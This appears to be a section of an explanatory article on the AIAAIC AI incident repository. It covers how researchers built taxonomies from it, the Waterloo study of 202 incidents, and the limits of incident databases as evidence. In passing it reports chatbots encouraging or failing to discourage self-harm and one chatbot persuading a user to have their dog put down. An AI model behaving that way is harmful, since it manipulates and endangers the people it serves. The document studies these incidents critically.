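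## What researchers and journalists have used it for, and where the record falls short

Researchers have mostly used the AIAAIC Repository as a source of cases for building taxonomies. They select entries on a theme, read each one and sort them into types of failure or harm. There is much less evidence of journalists using it, perhaps because a reporter who finds a story there can cite the original source it links to.

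### Early studies

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues challenged the assumption, which they saw in much of AI policy, that AI systems generally do what their makers claim. They relied partly on AIAAIC's spreadsheet, which then had over 800 cases. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had presented the technology as AI or data-driven and its failure had led to the reported harm. Their taxonomy has four groups: impossible tasks, such as predicting from a face whether someone is a criminal; engineering failures; failures after deployment; and false or exaggerated claims about a product.

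*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used AIAAIC cases to study how AI changes privacy risks. In August 2023 the repository had 1,049 cases, 364 of them with a privacy label. Two coders read the linked sources for all 364 and dropped 54, either because no AI was involved or because they saw no privacy risk to end users. They then checked a random sample of 69 unlabelled cases and found privacy risks in 11, which brought the total to 321.

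Researchers sorted cases from the repository into 12 types of risk, starting from a taxonomy that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006. One type, which has no counterpart in Solove's list, covers systems that infer traits such as sexual orientation from someone's face or voice.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether they needed data from the AIID. Of 50 randomly chosen AIID incidents that mentioned privacy, 30 were relevant, and their AIAAIC data already included 17 of those. The sample is small and covers only one topic, but it gives a rough idea of how much the two databases overlap.

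Abercrombie and colleagues mention another study, by Burema and colleagues, of 125 incidents in policing, education, politics, healthcare and the car industry, but do not name the source of its cases. The study is therefore not clear evidence that researchers used AIAAIC.

### The 2025 study of 202 incidents

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), by researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, goes further than the earlier taxonomies by covering who caused each incident, who revealed it and what happened afterwards.

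On 23 September 2024 the team downloaded 622 reports of cases from 2023 and 2024. They selected the 210 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues, removed duplicates, and added new cases each week until 1 November. Two researchers screened the resulting 206 reports and kept 202. Each case had to involve an AI system and an actual or potential harm that fitted published lists of privacy risks and ethical principles. It also had to be under formal investigation or have raised significant public concern.

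The two researchers coded the cases independently in weekly batches and met to settle disagreements. The table gives the most common codes. A case could have more than one.

| Question | Most common answers, with number of incidents |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Fake or non-consensual images, audio or video (78); reuse of personal data to run an AI feature (32); harmful or unpopular use of an AI tool (30); reuse of data for training (28) |
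| What caused it? | Lack of consent or transparency (81); abuse of AI tools (54); breaking the law (32) |
| Who was responsible? | Developers and their partners (67); malicious people (51); organisations using the system (38); public authorities using it (20) |
| Who revealed it? | Victims or the public (76); the media (49); police, courts or regulators (46); researchers or fact-checkers (22) |
| What followed? | Public backlash or concern (91); harm to an individual (56); harm to a group or the public (44); legal action or a penalty (42) |

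Organisational decisions helped cause 117 incidents, or 58%, while errors and bias in the AI contributed to 25, or 12%. AI developers disclosed only six incidents. All seven cases that combined non-consensual imagery with harassment targeted children. The team concludes that current governance is inadequate and recommends mandatory disclosure and better protection for children.

Some of these results depend heavily on how the team chose the cases. Lack of consent is a typical privacy complaint, so it was likely to rank high in a sample selected partly for its privacy labels. Selection also affects the finding that only 90 incidents, or 45%, involved concrete harm. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* interprets this as a shift away from the harms in earlier literature and towards reputational and operational consequences for companies. But AIAAIC accepts cases based on public criticism, and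 the team also accepted public concern as a criterion, so the sample would include many cases of backlash even if no such shift had occurred.

The team acknowledges that the study covers only two years and only public cases, and that it depends on reporters describing events truthfully. They add that their own background in privacy, security and deceptive design may have influenced the coding.

### Generative AI incidents

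Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined AIAAIC with the AIID and manually selected 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They coded the type of output, the harm, who suffered it, and the technical or human failure behind it.

Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents, many of them deepfakes. Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not been using the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI.

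They may be right, but they also warn that the press probably overreports deepfakes and that people hide unauthorised use of AI at work or university. If so, the databases would exaggerate harm to non-users. Their figures are good evidence that deepfakes hurt people who never chose to use AI, but much weaker evidence that non-users suffer the vast majority of the harm.

### Journalism and teaching

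Singer-Vine's description of the repository is the clearest sign of interest from a data journalist, but it recommends the data to others rather than using it to report a story. The 2023 AI Index, which is closer to a reference work than to journalism, used AIAAIC for counts. Abercrombie and colleagues surveyed users including people at Mozilla, Australia's national science agency and two universities, but they name no newsroom among these examples.

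The OECD's catalogue includes teachers among the repository's users, but the published classroom study, *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023), is about a different database, the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its exercise included questions about the domain of each incident and who was partly responsible. AIAAIC has columns covering both, so a teacher could probably run much the same exercise with AIAAIC's data.

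### Limits documented for AIAAIC

Filtering the repository by label misses many relevant cases. Lee and colleagues found privacy risks in 16% of the cases they checked that lacked the privacy label. If that rate held for all 685 cases without the label, about 109 of them involved privacy risks, and roughly three quarters of the relevant cases were labelled.

The Waterloo team checked 20 entries without a privacy or ethics label, and 12 met their definitions. At that rate, about 250 of the 412 unlabelled reports would have qualified, more than the 202 they analysed. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 160 to 320, and their definition of an ethical incident was broad. Even so, the percentages in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* describe the cases that AIAAIC's editors labelled, which may not resemble the rest.

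Both teams reply that the unlabelled cases showed the same patterns as the labelled ones. That is a reasonable defence of a taxonomy, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to count privacy incidents.

**Changing labels.** AIAAIC's columns have changed, and the Waterloo team also found its terminology inconsistent, so a category can grow simply because editors started using it more. Sidhu and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a scheme based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". Researchers can avoid both problems by saving a dated copy and recoding it themselves, as both teams did, but that takes a lot of work.

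The repository gives little detail on causes. It has no column for them, so the Waterloo team had to infer them from the written accounts. The team found no cause in 15 cases and no responsible party in 18. Agarwal and Nene add that neither AIAAIC nor the AIID gives a system's version number, so users often can't tell whether an incident involved a fault that the developer had already fixed.

An example in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* shows how much work a proper diagnosis can take. Idaho used a formula to set support for people with disabilities, and some of them suddenly lost much of that support. The state called the formula a trade secret until a class action forced it to disclose the details. The state turned out to have discarded two thirds of its records because of errors before building the formula. An incident entry can link to evidence like this once it exists, but a news story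 from the week of the cuts would not have included it.

A few volunteers select and check the cases, so the number of entries for a year depends partly on how much time they had. A drop in new entries is therefore weak evidence of a drop in incidents. The AIID has more help but is affected too. By 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions it had received, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

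### Limits shared by incident databases

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six conditions for a harm to appear in a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as the cause, and a record must survive. That record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's scope. Losses compound across the steps. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, for example, fewer than 2% would reach the database.

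Some types of incident are also more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can spread online within hours, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may go unnoticed and never enter the database. So fake content may not be the most common privacy or ethical harm from AI, even though it was the largest category in the Waterloo sample.

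The United States accounted for about half of AIAAIC's incidents in May 2024, partly because many AI companies are American. The Waterloo sample of the repository also includes entries on Kenya, India, Bangladesh and Burkina Faso. But a country with few entries could have little AI, few problems with it, or few reporters covering it in a language the editors read, and the counts alone don't show which of these is true.

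AIAAIC adds lawsuits and investigations before they are resolved, and researchers who reuse these entries can end up restating allegations as facts. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* reports a whistleblower's claim that a self-driving car company put growth ahead of safety. In another passage, it cites the same entry for the statement that companies have sold such technology "despite known safety issues". The original source is worth checking before treating a coded cause as established.

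A count of incidents does not show how often AI causes harm, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems without a problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from about 60% to 33%.

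The number of bad conversations therefore rose by two thirds, while their share fell from 60% to about 33%. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots, but they show that the rate can fall while the count rises, which someone looking only at the count would miss.

More reports alone would not solve this problem. As Kumar and colleagues point out, NASA warns that its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

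Databases organised around events are bad at recording damage that builds up over years. Li and colleagues found that generative AI's resource demands were a cause in only 3 of their 499 incidents. They also expect the databases to miss the gradual loss of creativity and critical thinking. AIAAIC's "issues" partly address this gap, since they could include a long-running dispute over a data centre's water use. But someone still has to complain publicly, and people often don't know that an algorithm has harmed them.

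### Can the record set a lower bound?

One defence of incident databases is that they set a minimum for the amount of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* calls this a "hard lower bound", arguing that the true amount can't be less than what the databases have recorded. Since most harms go unreported, it argues, even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable minimum for most types of harm.

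This works only if the entries record real harm. The Waterloo team found concrete harm in 90 of 202 cases, so their sample can establish a minimum of 90 harmful incidents, or possibly fewer, because some of those 90 may depend on disputed claims. The 45% share can't be assumed to hold for the whole repository, because it depends on which cases a collection accepts. In Kumar and colleagues' registry of AI agent failures, 87 of 92 safety failures without an attacker caused real harm, compared with 2 of 199 vulnerabilities that researchers or companies had responsibly disclosed.

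The chatbot example has the same problem. A language model searched the AIID for matching cases and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in 2025. Almost all came from two entries, an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas, neither of which was about an individual incident. Three other matches were safety tests. Only six entries described individual people who had harmed themselves or considered it. That makes six a believable minimum for individual cases, but the estimate of 10,014 is based on very different evidence.

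Li and colleagues also assumed the worst when a report did not establish whether anyone had been harmed. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. The researchers coded the decision as wrong and the owner as significantly harmed, though the report established neither. This approach may be useful for studying risk, but cases coded this way can't count towards a minimum.

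A usable minimum count from AIAAIC would therefore include only entries where the harm is well supported and an AI system contributed to it, and would count each event once. That count would probably be far below the true total. It could also greatly understate the number of victims, because a single event can harm many people. For example, one entry in the Waterloo sample describes an Indian algorithm that declared living people dead, and some older people lost their pensions as a result.

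### Does a taxonomy need a representative sample?

Using the repository to build a taxonomy is easier to defend. A researcher listing the kinds of privacy risk needs at least one good example of each, so it matters little if deepfakes are overrepresented. Lee and colleagues checked the unlabelled entries and found no new types of risk, which suggests that their list covered most of what was in the repository. But a type of harm that the press never reports would be missing from the repository altogether.

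Gaps in the record can also affect the categories researchers build from it. Lee and colleagues merged two of Solove's types, using someone's identity for one's own ends and spreading false information about them, because the two always occurred together in their cases. They accept that either could happen without the other, so a single case of one alone might have kept the types separate.

Entries without realised harm can still be useful for this work, since a near miss or a security test may reveal a new way for a system to fail. Others are mainly evidence of public opinion. The Waterloo sample includes South Korea's plan for AI textbooks, which the government delayed after more than 56,000 parents opposed it. The team coded the cause as a lack of trust in AI. The case is a good example of a controversy but not of harm caused by AI, because the parents feared what the textbooks might do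 to children.
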